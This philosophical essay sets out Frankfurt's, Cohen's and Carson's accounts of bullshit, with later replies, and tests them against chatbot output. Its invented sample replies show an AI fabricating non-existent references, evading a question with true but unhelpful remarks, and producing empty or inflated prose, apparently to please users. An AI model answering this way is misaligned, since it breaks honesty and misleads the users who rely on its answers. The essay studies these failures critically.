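# Philosophical analyses of bullshit and how they apply to text written by language models

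## What a definition of bullshit has to settle

"Bullshit" is a coarse English word for nonsense, bluff and empty talk. It became a topic in analytic philosophy in 1986, when the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, described the bullshitter as someone who does not care whether what he says is true and hides this from his audience. In 2002 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *Deeper into Bullshit* that academic writing contains a different kind, text so obscure that nobody can clarify it without changing what it says. Philosophers have since proposed many rival definitions. The dispute became practical in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in fluent prose, and critics began to call it a bullshitter. *Output first* (Wyatt 2026) cites seven pieces from 2022 and 2023 that did so.

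People also use "bullshit" loosely, as a term of abuse for almost anything they dislike. Frankfurt warned that any strict set of conditions would therefore be somewhat arbitrary. Cohen accepts the warning and looks only for uses in which the word has a fairly specific meaning, different from that of similar words, without assuming that there is only one such meaning. So a football fan who shouts the word at a referee's decision is not a counterexample to a theory of bullshit.

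### The text, the act and the agent

A definition may need to cover bullshit, bullshitting and bullshitters. Bullshit is a text, such as a sentence, a chapter or a chatbot's reply. Bullshitting is an act by a speaker or writer, and calling an agent a bullshitter attributes a habit or an aim to it. Writers on the subject easily confuse the three. In an early article about ChatGPT, Ethan Mollick called it a "consummate bullshitter" in a technical sense, which he explained by describing bullshit as "convincing-sounding nonsense, devoid of truth". Fisher (2024) points out that this confuses the act with its product. Even if a program produced a great deal of convincing nonsense, it would still be an open question whether it had performed any act of bullshitting.

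Cohen gives human cases in which the text is bullshit or the act is bullshitting, but not both. In one, an honest reader finds a passage of bullshit in a book, believes it and repeats it to a friend. What she says is bullshit, but Cohen sees no reason to say that she is bullshitting. In the opposite case, someone tries to produce bullshit but says something sensible by accident.

"Bullshitter" is also ambiguous, which Cohen explains by comparing it with "killer". A weed-killer is a killer because it tends to kill, though it has no intentions. A would-be assassin who always misses is a killer in another sense, because he aims to kill. Likewise, a bullshitter may be someone disposed to produce bullshit, for whatever reason, or someone who aims to produce it, even if he rarely succeeds. Someone who produces a single piece of bullshit by mistake is a bullshitter in neither sense. The first sense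 will matter for machines, since a thing can have a disposition without having aims.

### Which comes first

A definition of one of the three words will usually yield definitions of the others, and philosophers disagree about which to define first. For example, we define falsehood without mentioning liars, and then define a liar as someone who tries to say something false. Cohen asks whether we can likewise define "bullshit" without mentioning the bullshitter, or whether a text counts as bullshit only because a bullshitter produced it.

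He finds both orders in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Its first sense of the noun is "nonsense, rubbish", which a sincere writer can produce as readily as a fraud. The second sense is "trivial or insincere talk or writing", and insincerity is a fact about the speaker. The entry for the verb has the same split, between talking nonsense and bluffing, and only bluffing has to be intentional.

This gives rise to two families of accounts, which cover most of the later literature. On a process-based account, a text is bullshit because of how, or in what state of mind, someone or something produced it. Forgery works this way, since a forged banknote is a forgery because of where it came from, even if it is a perfect copy. On an output-based account, a text is bullshit because of features of the text itself, whoever produced it. Misspelling is similar, since a misspelt word is misspelt no matter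 who or what typed it.

Cohen's match between dictionary and theory is a little looser than it looks. "Trivial" belongs to the second sense, yet a reader can often see that a remark is trivial without knowing whether the speaker is sincere. Cohen concedes that "trivial" and "insincere" differ in this respect and says he will emphasize "insincere". The dictionary illustrates the distinction, but we shouldn't rely much on its numbering.

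The two kinds of account can lead to different verdicts on the same text. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics discusses the tweets of the spirituality writer Deepak Chopra, which a group of psychologists had used as their model of sentences that seem meaningful but lack content. The tweets are bullshit if judged by their content. But Chopra may care deeply whether they are true, and if he does, they aren't bullshit by Frankfurt's definition. The post also observes that Donald Trump's bullshit can be quite clear, so a test of clarity would miss it.

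Cohen also has a moral reason for attending to the order. On a process-based account, a critic who calls a text bullshit accuses its author of something, and the evidence is in the author's head. Cohen quotes a sentence by the French Marxist Étienne Balibar as a wonderful paradigm of bullshit, but adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. He concludes that critics should attack the product because, unlike the process, it is visible.

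The phrase "features of the text itself" covers more than the wording. Cohen counts gross insensitivity to empirical evidence among the possible defects of an argument, and no one can detect that from the words alone. An output-based account may consider how a text relates to the facts or to the question someone asked, but it leaves out the producer's state of mind.

### Lying, assertion and the language model

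All of these accounts use two related notions, assertion and lying. To assert something is, roughly, to put it forward as true. Kotzee, who has written on bullshit and assertion, notes that the most basic accounts explain assertion by its social function of conveying truth. To lie, on the standard definition, is to say what one believes to be false with the intent to deceive, although *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers now deny that the intent is necessary. Because lying depends on what the speaker believes, a liar who is mistaken about the facts may say something true. Lying also requires a statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), nobody can lie merely by leaving something out, so a speaker can keep an audience from learning the truth by carefully choosing true remarks, without lying.

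A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting it until it is good at estimating the next word or piece of a word. Fisher describes the result, very roughly, as a system of coordinates for words, like longitude and latitude but with hundreds or thousands of dimensions; "dog" and "cat" might share a position on a dimension for animacy and differ on one for the noises they make. Given "The dog barks at the", the model gives high probabilities to "cat" and "postman", a partly random step selects one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Developers then train the model further on feedback, rewarding replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly for correctness, among other things. Many chatbots can now also search the web and use what they find. The output is very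 often true, because the patterns in the training text and the later corrections both favour truths such as "The capital of France is Paris", but it can also be false and is just as fluent when it is.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or aims. Fisher writes that chatbots seem to contribute to conversations without having thoughts or intentions. Wyatt calls it highly contentious whether they can have a concern for truth, though he allows that better models, and a better understanding of them, may one day justify describing them in more human terms. Most analyses of bullshit were written before this question was pressing, and, as Fisher observes, they assume that bullshitters have mental states.

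The choice of definition determines how much a reader must know about machine minds before calling a machine's text bullshit. If bullshit requires a speaker who hides his indifference to the truth, and models have no aims, then nothing they produce is bullshit, because they hide nothing. If it requires only that the producer lack concern for truth, and models have no concerns, then everything they produce is bullshit, even when it is true. With an output-based definition, the reader can judge the text without settling whether models have aims or concerns.

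Machine-made bullshit is older than chatbots. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, notes that the 2015 paper by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues, which began the experimental study of "pseudo-profound bullshit", used sentences that simple programs had assembled at random. One of the programs was called "The New Age Bullshit Generator". No one supposes that it had attitudes, so Cova takes the example as evidence against most process-based accounts, which have trouble explaining how its sentences could be bullshit. A defender of these accounts could reply that the psychologists were using the word in the dictionary's other sense, and Cohen's division of the subject makes that reply plausible.

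### Five sample outputs

General claims about "what chatbots say" are hard to assess, so the five invented replies below serve as fixed examples for testing each account.

1. The non-existent references. A user asks for five articles on whether homework improves exam results. The reply lists five, with plausible authors, journals, years and page numbers. None of the articles exists.
2. The correct answer. A user asks when the Berlin Wall opened. The reply gives 9 November 1989, which any encyclopaedia confirms.
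3. The evasive reply. A user asks whether a government's job-subsidy policy reduced unemployment. The reply is that unemployment has many causes, that the policy took effect after a long parliamentary debate, and that labour markets differ from region to region. Every remark is true, and the user still does not know whether the policy reduced unemployment.
4. The line about attention. A user asks what attention is, and the reply reads: "Attention is the silence in which form remembers itself."
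5. The inflated summary. A user pastes in a note saying that Tuesday's meeting will now take place on Wednesday, and asks for a summary. The reply calls the change "a strategic realignment of the team's temporal commitments".

People usually complain that chatbots say false things, and a confident false output is called a "hallucination". Only the non-existent references fit that complaint. A fact-checker would find no false sentence in the evasive reply. The inflated summary is arguably accurate, since the team's commitments did shift in time. A fact-checker would not know how to check the line about attention. If these replies share a fault with the made-up references, that fault is not falsehood, which is a reason to want a concept of bullshit.

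The same model could produce all five by the same cycle of prediction and selection. A process-based account that describes the process only in those general terms will therefore imply the same verdict on all five. A more detailed account could allow different verdicts, for example by distinguishing a reply written after a search from one written without a search.

### Three tests

A definition of bullshit has to settle what it requires of the producer. It could require a full set of beliefs, concerns and intentions, or only that the producer emitted the text. A demanding definition is no worse when applied to people, who have all of these attitudes. It causes difficulty only with machines, because anyone applying it must either defend the claim that the model has the required attitude or find a substitute for it.

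An account of bullshit should also be able to distinguish machine-written text that is bullshit from machine-written text that is not. In one of Wyatt's examples, ChatGPT gives him a list of five nonexistent articles on theories of truth. In another, the chatbot Claude reads a draft of his own paper and finds real flaws in the argument that he had missed. It is natural to call the list bullshit but odd to call Claude's feedback bullshit. Following the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, Wyatt counts it against an account if it cannot separate the two cases. Among the sample outputs, the correct answer about the Berlin Wall plays the same role as Claude's feedback.

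This test is not neutral. Frankfurt holds that bullshit can be true, and someone who shares his view may say that a correct date from an indifferent source is still bullshit. An account that calls everything a model writes bullshit may be defensible, but it doesn't help the user decide which of the five replies to rely on, and its defenders have to explain why a correct, checkable answer deserves the same name as a fabricated one.

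Finally, a definition must classify human cases correctly, because one that fits machines but is wrong about people would define something other than bullshit. Cova describes a student who gives correct answers in an exam but cares only about the grade. It would be strange to call those answers bullshit, so a definition that includes them is too wide. Cohen's honest reader, who repeats a passage of nonsense in good faith, suggests that a definition based only on sincerity is too narrow.

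Counterexamples of this kind need care. Cohen's first draft used examples of obscure academic prose to refute Frankfurt. He then decided that Frankfurt had been trying to explain bullshit in everyday life, while he himself had been trying to explain bullshit in academia, so he kept the examples as cases of a different kind and no longer as refutations. A human case therefore counts against an account only if it belongs to the kind of bullshit the account is meant to explain. This is hard to judge for Frankfurt's account, because he wrote of the "essence" of bullshit without limiting his account to a particular kind.

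## Frankfurt's account of concealed indifference to truth

Frankfurt's essay, which Princeton University Press republished as a short book in 2005, develops its definition through a series of examples rather than stating it in one place. The definition has two requirements, which come from different examples. The first, that the speaker not care whether what he says is true, comes mainly from an anecdote about a woman in a nursing home, who hides nothing. The second, that he hide this indifference, comes later, from comparisons with bluffing, counterfeiting and lying. The two requirements do not fit together perfectly, which explains some of the disagreement about what Frankfurt meant.

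### Humbug and the Fourth of July orator

Frankfurt begins with the philosopher Max Black's definition of "humbug" as deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes that falls short of lying and often involves pretentious words or deeds. Frankfurt assumes that humbug and bullshit differ mainly in politeness, and he examines the definition phrase by phrase. He argues that if humbug has to be deceptive, it depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, as lying does, and cannot be only a property of the words. His account is therefore concerned almost from the start with how a statement is produced. He drops pretentiousness from the definition because wanting to seem grand is a common motive for bullshit but not an essential part of it.

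Frankfurt suggests that Black's phrase "short of lying" refers to misrepresenting one's own mind without, strictly, lying about it. For example, someone who lies about how much money he has in his pocket misrepresents both the amount and his own belief about it, but he makes a statement only about the amount. His listener infers the belief.

A Fourth of July orator seems to fit Black's account of humbug. He talks bombastically about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided Founding Fathers. He is not trying to give anyone a false belief about American history, and he does not much care what the audience believes about it. He wants them to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about religion and the nation's origins. Frankfurt agrees that this is humbug but says that Black has missed the essential character of bullshit. The reason becomes clear only near the end of the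 essay, where Frankfurt says that a bullshitter need not misrepresent even his own beliefs. The orator might believe every word, but he misrepresents his enterprise, since he appears to be telling people about their history when he is really promoting himself.

### Wittgenstein and the run-over dog

Frankfurt next argues that bullshit need not be shoddy work, although the word suggests it is, because excrement is not designed. Advertisers, publicists and politicians produce some of the clearest cases of bullshit, yet they research their audiences and choose their words carefully. Any laxity in their work is therefore not a lack of attention to detail.

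Frankfurt identifies the laxity using a story told by Fania Pascal, who taught the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein Russian. When Wittgenstein visited her just after she had her tonsils out, she told him she felt like a run-over dog. He was disgusted, and replied that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts it happened quite like this, and finds the reaction absurdly intolerant if it did. He accepts the story anyway and asks what Pascal's Wittgenstein could be objecting to.

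As Wittgenstein hears it, Pascal describes her feeling without trying to get the description right. She claims to feel bad in the particular way that run-over dogs do, but she has only the vaguest idea what that is. She is not lying, since she does feel bad and knows that run-over dogs feel bad. Nor has she made a careless mistake, which would require trying to describe the feeling correctly. Frankfurt says that her statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor on a belief that it is false, and he regards this "indifference to how things really are" as essential to bullshit.

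This is the indifference condition. The speaker presents something as a description of how things are and does not care whether it is true. Both parts matter, because Wittgenstein would not have complained if he had taken the remark as a joke. But the condition does not mention deception. Frankfurt guesses that Pascal was only trying to speak colourfully, and nothing suggests that she wanted to pass herself off as an expert on injured dogs. Commentators sometimes overlook this. *Bullshit Assertion* (Kotzee, 2019) quotes the sentence about the two missing beliefs as a description of the Fourth of July orator, who does have something to hide, and so makes the two conditions look more closely connected than they are in Frankfurt's essay.

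### Bull sessions, bluffs and the concealment condition

Frankfurt's discussion of "bull sessions" implies that indifference to truth is not enough to make a statement bullshit. In a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound and see how others react. Nobody assumes that the speakers mean what they say. Frankfurt writes that their statements resemble bullshit because a concern with truth does not fully constrain them, but differ from it because there is "no pretense" that the usual connection between speech and belief still holds.

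Frankfurt then turns to bluffing. One of the dictionary's examples is a passage by the poet Ezra Pound in which a speaker demands that someone name the books of the Bible and not bullshit him. The speaker suspects the other man of claiming knowledge he doesn't have. Frankfurt thinks bluffing is more about fakery than falsity, which leads him to a second statement about the essence of bullshit, that it is "phony".

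Frankfurt introduces the concealment condition by contrasting bullshit with lying. Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth, but the liar hides that he wants us to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that whether his statements are true is of no central interest to him. Frankfurt says the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about this, and that his "only indispensably distinctive characteristic" is that he misrepresents what he is up to.

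It is then unclear whether Pascal's remark is bullshit. Like the people in a bull session, she is indifferent to the truth and conceals nothing. One could separate the cases by what the listeners expect. Everyone in a bull session knows that the speakers aren't committed to what they say, whereas Wittgenstein assumes that Pascal is, so she gives a false impression just by making a statement in the ordinary way. But Frankfurt later requires an attempt to deceive, and a speaker can give a false impression without attempting to.

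*The Wrong of Bullshit* (2023) argues that Frankfurt's most developed definition, from his 2006 book *On Truth*, excludes unintentional bullshit. The definition requires a speaker to be indifferent to the truth of his assertions and to hide this in order to manipulate his audience. Nobody can try to hide something he is unaware of, so a person who mindlessly repeats a phrase cannot meet the definition. If Pascal's remark is bullshit, it is unintentional and therefore excluded. The definition also has an awkward result when combined with Frankfurt's view that habitual bullshitting weakens a person's ability to attend to the facts. Someone in whom this ability had weakened far enough would no longer notice his own indifference and could not hide it, so by Frankfurt's definition he would have stopped bullshitting.

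Brazen speakers pose the opposite problem. The philosophers Kenyon and Saul describe Donald Trump and Boris Johnson as notoriously uninterested in telling the truth, and often apparently uninterested even in making their falsehoods plausible. A speaker who made no effort to look truthful would meet the indifference condition but fail the concealment condition. One could reply that he is still pretending, because he uses the ordinary form of assertion and, as Kenyon and Saul note of Trump, many people believe him. But this again weakens the requirement from trying to deceive to giving an impression.

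### Why bullshit can be true

A speaker can be indifferent to the truth, and conceal that indifference, whether or not what they say is true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit because the bullshitter fakes things but does not necessarily get them wrong.

According to Frankfurt, a liar wants to insert a single falsehood at one point in someone's beliefs. It has to fit with the truths around it, so the liar must think he knows what those truths are. A bullshitter doesn't have this constraint. He picks statements that suit his purpose, whether or not they are true, and is prepared to make up the context too. For example, Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator might say, correctly, that Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776, but he would have said it just as readily if it had been false, provided he could get away with it.

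Frankfurt also uses the contrast to argue that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. Honest speakers and liars both respond to the facts as they understand them, whereas someone who gets used to saying whatever suits him may lose the habit of attending to the facts at all. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, finds this prediction far-fetched for most bullshitters. He imagines an advertiser, Edwina, who works tirelessly on a commercial for a weight-loss pill and has never asked herself whether the pill is safe. She is indifferent to the truth about the pill, but she has to care about the truth about what viewers will believe. Reitsma calls her indifference "local", and thinks that "global" indifference, to truth in general, is much less common. Frankfurt's examples require only local indifference, although his phrase "how things really are" suggests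 the global kind.

### What "indifferent" can mean

Even about a single statement, a speaker can be indifferent in several ways, and the essay gives some support to each.

A speaker may have no view. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) traces the oldest formal definition of bullshit to a 2009 paper by M. Caminada, who uses this reading. Write C*p* for "the speaker states *p*" and B*p* for "the speaker believes *p*". The speaker bullshits when

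C*p* ∧ ¬B*p* ∧ ¬B¬*p*

In words, he states *p* without believing that it is true or that it is false. The formula includes no audience and no intention to deceive. It fits Pascal, and it fits Frankfurt's remark that bullshitting, unlike lying, does not require the speaker to think he knows the truth. But Frankfurt's remark allows the speaker to have a view, and the formula does not. Reitsma points out that the orator might idly believe what he says about God and America. The formula is also too wide, since a doctor who has to guess between two diagnoses may believe neither and care intensely which is right.

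A speaker may instead have a view that does not guide what he says, as the orator does. This better fits Frankfurt's claim about what a statement is "grounded" in, because a speaker can hold a belief without basing his statement on it.

The bullshitter may instead care only about the effect of his words. Frankfurt writes that he attends to the facts only where they bear on his getting away with what he says. This is easily confused with having a view that does not guide one's speech, but the two differ. Cova's exam student cares only about his grade and wants the truth purely as a means to it, yet his beliefs guide his answers, since he would change an answer if he came to think it false. He is indifferent to truth only if caring solely about effect is enough for indifference.

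Finally, a speaker may lack concern for the truth without any strategy. *The Wrong of Bullshit* describes a woman who secretly despised her uncle but offers condolences at his funeral out of habitual politeness, without considering whether she is sorry. A job applicant might become careless about accuracy because of exhaustion.

Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, classifies examples of bullshit and explains the indifference differently. She argues that bullshitters are indifferent to "discursive responsibility", roughly a speaker's responsibility for what she says. This responsibility normally pushes speakers to care about truth, and liars, unlike bullshitters, must take it on. Her proposal helps to sort the cases above. The guessing doctor has no view but can still take responsibility for the guess, and the exam student knows that the examiner will hold him to his answers. In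 a bull session the participants suspend the responsibility by common consent, and Frankfurt says that they enjoy "a certain irresponsibility". When Pound's speaker wants to hear the books of the Bible, he is demanding that the other man stand behind his claim.

Zubia Landa adds that people tolerate bullshitters more than liars, and that this lets bullshitters evade responsibility. She suggests that the tolerance may depend on the context, how the speaker constructs the utterance, and the speaker's social position. If so, studying only the speaker's attitude will not explain how bullshitting works.

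These readings presuppose different kinds of speaker. A speaker whose views fail to guide what she says must have beliefs, and if she chooses her words for reasons, she could have let those beliefs influence them. A speaker who cares only about effect must have aims. Indifference to responsibility makes most sense for someone whom others could hold responsible. But having no view and lacking concern are negative conditions, which things without minds easily meet. A speaking clock has no belief about whether it is noon and no concern for accuracy. If its announcements count as statements, then by Caminada's formula the clock bullshits whenever it gives the correct time.

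Most people would say the clock is not indifferent, because it could never have cared. Frankfurt's language suggests he would agree. He faults Pascal because "she is not even trying", which is a fault only in someone who could try. His worry about losing the habit of attending to the facts applies only to someone who had the habit. Still, he never states that the speaker must have been able to care, so anyone who applies the indifference condition to a machine has to decide whether to add that requirement.

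### Ordinary liars

Frankfurt distinguishes liars from bullshitters by their concern with the truth. But liars, too, usually care about truth only as a means. Frankfurt himself discusses St Augustine, who divided lies into eight types and reserved the name "real lie" for those told purely for the pleasure of deceiving. Such lies are rare, since people nearly always lie to get something. If bullshitters are people who say whatever suits their purpose, ordinary liars seem to be bullshitters too, and the distinction may not hold.

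Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, work through the problem with four liars:

- Jerry would rather watch television than accept Ben's dinner invitation, so he says that he is having dinner with his mother.
- Some children send a stranger the wrong way to the library for the fun of it.
- An orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree in order to look patriotic, although her research has convinced her that it is false.
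- Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip to Chicago, so she says that it always rains there at that time of year, while believing the opposite.

The children want to say something false, so they are not indifferent to truth. The orator both lies and bullshits, as Frankfurt accepted in 2002 that advertisers who know their product's faults can do. Jerry seems to be lying without bullshitting. Louise is harder to classify because, like Jerry, she wants her listener to believe her, but she cares about the weather only because it might help her sell an umbrella.

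One response is that Jerry and Louise are both bullshitting, since each has a goal other than truth or falsehood. Fallis argued for this in 2015, and it turns bullshitting into an aspect of ordinary lying. Another response, which Stokke and Fallis defended in 2017, is that neither is bullshitting, because both are trying to get a particular answer to a question accepted. In the 2025 paper they explore a way to say that Louise is bullshitting and Jerry is not. A speaker is not guided by the truth in saying *p*, they suggest, if there is some reason R for which both of these hold:

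- if she believed that *p* was true, she would say *p* for reason R;
- if she believed that *p* was false, she would say *p* for reason R.

The orator would tell the cherry-tree story to look patriotic whatever she believed about it. Stokke and Fallis argue that Louise, likewise, would mention the rain to sell the umbrella whatever she believed about the weather. But if Jerry really were having dinner with his mother, he would say so because it was true, so his reason depends on his belief. In support, they argue that even if Louise had believed her claim, Tom could fairly object that she was only saying it to make a sale, whereas the same objection to a truthful Jerry would be odd.

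The test explains how bullshit can be true, because a speaker can believe what she says and still fail to be guided by its truth. It also doesn't count Cova's student as a bullshitter, since he would not write an answer he thought false. Its weak point is the distinction between Jerry and Louise, which depends on what motives we assume they have. Stokke and Fallis concede in a note that Jerry would arguably be bullshitting too if his overriding aim were to avoid the dinner, and it is easy to imagine that it is.

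Stokke and Fallis also use "guided by the truth" in a different sense from Frankfurt. When Frankfurt says that truth guides the liar, he means that the liar uses his beliefs to design a falsehood that will work. Louise presumably does this as much as Jerry. Stokke and Fallis ask whether the speaker's *reason* for speaking would change if her belief changed. So Louise may be guided by the truth in Frankfurt's sense but not in theirs.

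### What the account requires of a producer

Read literally, Frankfurt's account requires a speaker that presents statements as descriptions of how things are and chooses them for some purpose. The speaker must be indifferent to whether the statements are true, and the most natural sense of "indifferent" applies only to something that could have cared. It must also try to hide this indifference from its audience, so it needs some grasp of what the audience will think. Stokke and Fallis's test is no easier to apply to a machine, because it concerns what the speaker would say, and why, if its beliefs were different.

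Writers on language models disagree about how much of Frankfurt's account to keep. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats intent as inessential and argues that a system is bullshitting if its training rewards do not depend on truth, so there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. This extends Frankfurt's indifference condition but is hard to reconcile with his claim that the bullshitter necessarily attempts to deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, which assumes they have the mental states his account requires. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) concludes that the charge of bullshit does not hold in Frankfurt's exact sense.

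The answer to that question determines how to classify the five non-existent references in the sample outputs, though the user would see the same authors, journals and page numbers in every case. If the model was trying to give real articles and got them wrong, the list is a mistake. If it believed that no such articles existed and wanted the user to think they did, the list is a lie, and perhaps also bullshit by Stokke and Fallis's test. If it wanted only to satisfy the user, did not care whether the articles existed, and tried to pass the list off as the result of knowledge, the list is bullshit. In that case, the correct date for the opening of the Berlin Wall is bullshit too, if the model gave it with the same aims and the same indifference to truth. If the model has no beliefs or aims, the list is none of these things.

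## Carson's bullshitters who care about saying true things

On Frankfurt's account, the verdict on a text depends on whether its producer cared if it was true. The philosopher Thomas Carson, in a 2010 book and a 2016 article, objects that some people bullshit while taking great care to say only true things. He attributes three claims to Frankfurt and offers counterexamples to all of them:

- Bullshit requires an intention to deceive others.
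- Bullshit falls short of lying.
- The essence of bullshit is a lack of concern with the truth of what one says.

The list is a fair summary of the essay. The intention to deceive is the concealment condition, and the lack of concern is the indifference condition. The phrase "short of lying" comes from Black's definition of humbug, which Frankfurt used as his starting point.

### A lie that may also be bullshit

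*Bullshit, trust, and evidence* (Briciu, 2021) discusses a case from Carson's book that counts against the idea that bullshit falls short of lying. An administrator at a university that is very intolerant of atheists asks a teacher whether the teacher's friend and colleague is one. The friend is an atheist and would be harmed if the administrator found out. The teacher fears that the administrator would see through a flat denial, so he says that as a boy his friend always went to church and loved singing Christmas carols. He knows this is false, but he isn't worried that anyone will find out. Carson calls the answer evasive bullshit, and it is plainly also a lie.

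Briciu accepts that the answer is evasive and misleading but denies that it is bullshit. In his view, the teacher does nothing wrong beyond lying about the carols and suggesting, by giving an irrelevant answer, that his friend is not an atheist.

Even if Carson is right about the label, the case is only a small problem for Frankfurt, who had accepted by 2002 that a speaker can lie and bullshit at once. The teacher also fits the indifference condition rather well, since he would have told the story about the carols for the same reason if it had been true. A speaker who would drop a remark as soon as she thought it false is a more serious problem for Frankfurt.

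### The politician and the student

Carson's best-known example is a politician who is asked whether she would be willing to nominate supporters of *Roe v. Wade* to the US Supreme Court. *Roe* was the Court's 1973 ruling that the constitution protects a right to abortion, and the Court overturned it in 2022. The politician opposes abortion but wants the votes of people who support abortion rights. She may lose those votes if she says no, but yes would be false, and Cova points out that she does not want to be caught saying something false on television.

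So she gives neither answer. She says that this is only one of many things to consider in a nomination. She calls the Court a venerable institution and says the Founding Fathers wisely intended it to be the pillar of "our blessed democracy" that it is. She says that it needs outstanding people and that she would nominate someone with a fine legal mind and enough experience who shares her philosophy of following the Constitution "as it is written".

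This seems to be bullshit because it has the form of an answer but does not answer the question. Cova calls it completely uninformative about what she was asked, which is slightly too strong. Opponents of *Roe* had long argued that the written Constitution contains no right to abortion, so an informed listener could take her last remark as a hint. But a voter who missed the hint would learn nothing about her intentions.

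Carson's example works even if she doesn't care about the truth of everything she says. No journalist is going to prove her wrong about whether the Founding Fathers were wise, and she would probably praise them whatever she believed. Frankfurt could call this praise bullshit for the same reason he applies the word to his Fourth of July orator. But she could have avoided the question just as well by saying only that there are many things to consider and that experience matters, both of which are true.

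Carson also gives the example of a student who bullshits in an exam. Suppose the student is asked why the Weimar Republic collapsed and has not done the reading. He knows that the examiner gives some credit for true remarks and deducts marks for errors, and that a blank page earns nothing. So he writes that the collapse was a complex process with political, economic and social causes, which historians have interpreted in different ways. He leaves out a date he is unsure of. He is as careful about the truth as the politician who hides her answer, but he is trying to hide that he doesn't have one.

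The student may not even be trying to hide what he is doing. Suppose he knows that the examiner has read hundreds of such paragraphs and will recognise this one immediately, but he writes it anyway because he might get two marks under the marking scheme. He doesn't intend to deceive the examiner, who would still be inclined to call the paragraph bullshit. Frankfurt could compare this with a bull session, but people in a bull session have agreed to suspend the usual expectations, whereas the examiner still expects an answer. The student is therefore a better counterexample than the politician to the claim that bullshit requires an intention to deceive.

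Carson's student also differs from Cova's, who gives correct answers but cares only about the grade. Both want to write true sentences to get marks, but only Cova's student is trying to answer the question.

### What the cases refute

If the politician is bullshitting, a speaker can bullshit while caring whether her words are true. Carson concludes that Frankfurt was wrong to call indifference to the truth of what one says the essence of bullshit.

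However, the politician meets the concealment condition, since she hides that she is not trying to answer. A reader who thinks Frankfurt defines bullshit only as misrepresenting what one is up to could accept Carson's example without changing that definition.

The cases also do not show that bullshit is independent of the speaker's attitudes. The politician still aims to evade the question, and this may be what makes her speech bullshit. To test this, we would need a case where someone says the same words without that aim. Suppose a nervous candidate mishears the question as a general one about what makes a good judge, and gives the same speech in good faith. The voter learns as little from her as from the politician. Some people will call her speech bullshit for that reason, and others will say that she only misheard. We cannot tell from the original case who is right, because the politician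 both aims to evade the question and fails to answer it.

Carson anticipates the objection that his examples belong to a different kind of bullshit from the one Frankfurt described. He discusses Cohen's distinction between bullshit and bullshitting, and argues that his examples are cases of bullshitting, the activity Frankfurt meant to analyse. This is convincing for the politician, who very closely resembles Frankfurt's orator. It also means that Carson is objecting to one description of the bullshitter's state of mind, not proposing an output-based account. His examples are compatible with a different description of that state of mind.

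### Replies on Frankfurt's behalf

A defender of Frankfurt might say that the politician doesn't really care about the truth, because she cares only about staying out of trouble. Cova rejects this amendment as too broad. He imagines a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than the truth, but knows that only true theories will win it. The scientist therefore checks his evidence scrupulously and corrects his theories when they fail. If caring about truth only as a means counted as indifference, the scientist would be bullshitting whenever he presented his results, which is very hard to believe.

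Another reply is that the politician is indifferent to the truth of what she conveys, though not of what she says. Briciu supports this reading of Frankfurt with an example adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice. Ann asks Bea whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea, but she knows that Smith often travels to New York for some reason, and she wants to seem well informed. She replies that he has been visiting New York a lot lately. Ann will infer that he has a girlfriend there, an unstated suggestion of the kind Grice called an implicature. Bea knows that her statement is true but doesn't care whether the implicature is, so she is a Frankfurtian bullshitter after all.

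The politician is different from Bea. If she conveys that she has an open mind about *Roe*, or that she has answered the question, she conveys something she believes is false. She is then misleading people as a liar would, so she is not indifferent to the truth. But she may convey nothing that definite, only a general impression of being thoughtful and moderate. Cova makes a similar point about the inflated wording of restaurant menus, where it is not clear that the writer implies any precise proposition. The reply works for bullshitters who insinuate things they have no view about, but not for Carson's politician.

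Reitsma's version does cover the politician. He treats bullshitting as deceptive insinuation and sets aside Frankfurt's claim that carelessness about truth is essential to it. One of his examples is Winnie, an advertiser who knows that her commercial falsely suggests that a pill is safe. She counts as bullshitting, although she isn't careless about the facts. Reitsma also explains why someone in the politician's position would choose true sentences, since a person who only insinuates can later say, accurately, "I never actually said that!" This describes evasive politicians well, but it defends Frankfurt by giving up the claim that Carson attacked.

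Kenny Easwaran's account, as Stokke and Fallis report it, is closer to Frankfurt's. Under one part of his definition, a speaker bullshits if her primary goal does not involve getting the hearer to trust her honesty and so believe what she says. The politician qualifies because her plan does not depend on anyone believing that judges need experience. The difficulty is that Cova's exam student also seems to qualify, since his primary goal is a grade and the examiner already knows the answers.

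Don Fallis defended Frankfurt in a 2015 paper, "Frankfurt Wasn't Bullshitting!". According to Briciu, Fallis counts an assertion as bullshit exactly when the speaker doesn't care whether the inquiry moves towards the truth, moves away from it or makes no progress. An inquiry is a shared attempt to find something out, such as whom the politician would nominate. This looks like the right kind of change, because it keeps Frankfurt's idea of indifference but applies it to the progress of the conversation instead of the speaker's own sentence. A speaker could then care whether each sentence is true and still not care whether the inquiry gets closer to the truth.

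Read literally, though, the definition still doesn't count the politician as a bullshitter, because she cares a great deal about where the inquiry goes and wants it to stay where it is. Fallis could answer that she cares about this only as a means to winning votes, and that such caring doesn't count. But that answer would make ordinary liars bullshitters too, which Fallis accepted in 2015. He and Andreas Stokke later tried to avoid this result by defining the indifference in relation to particular questions.

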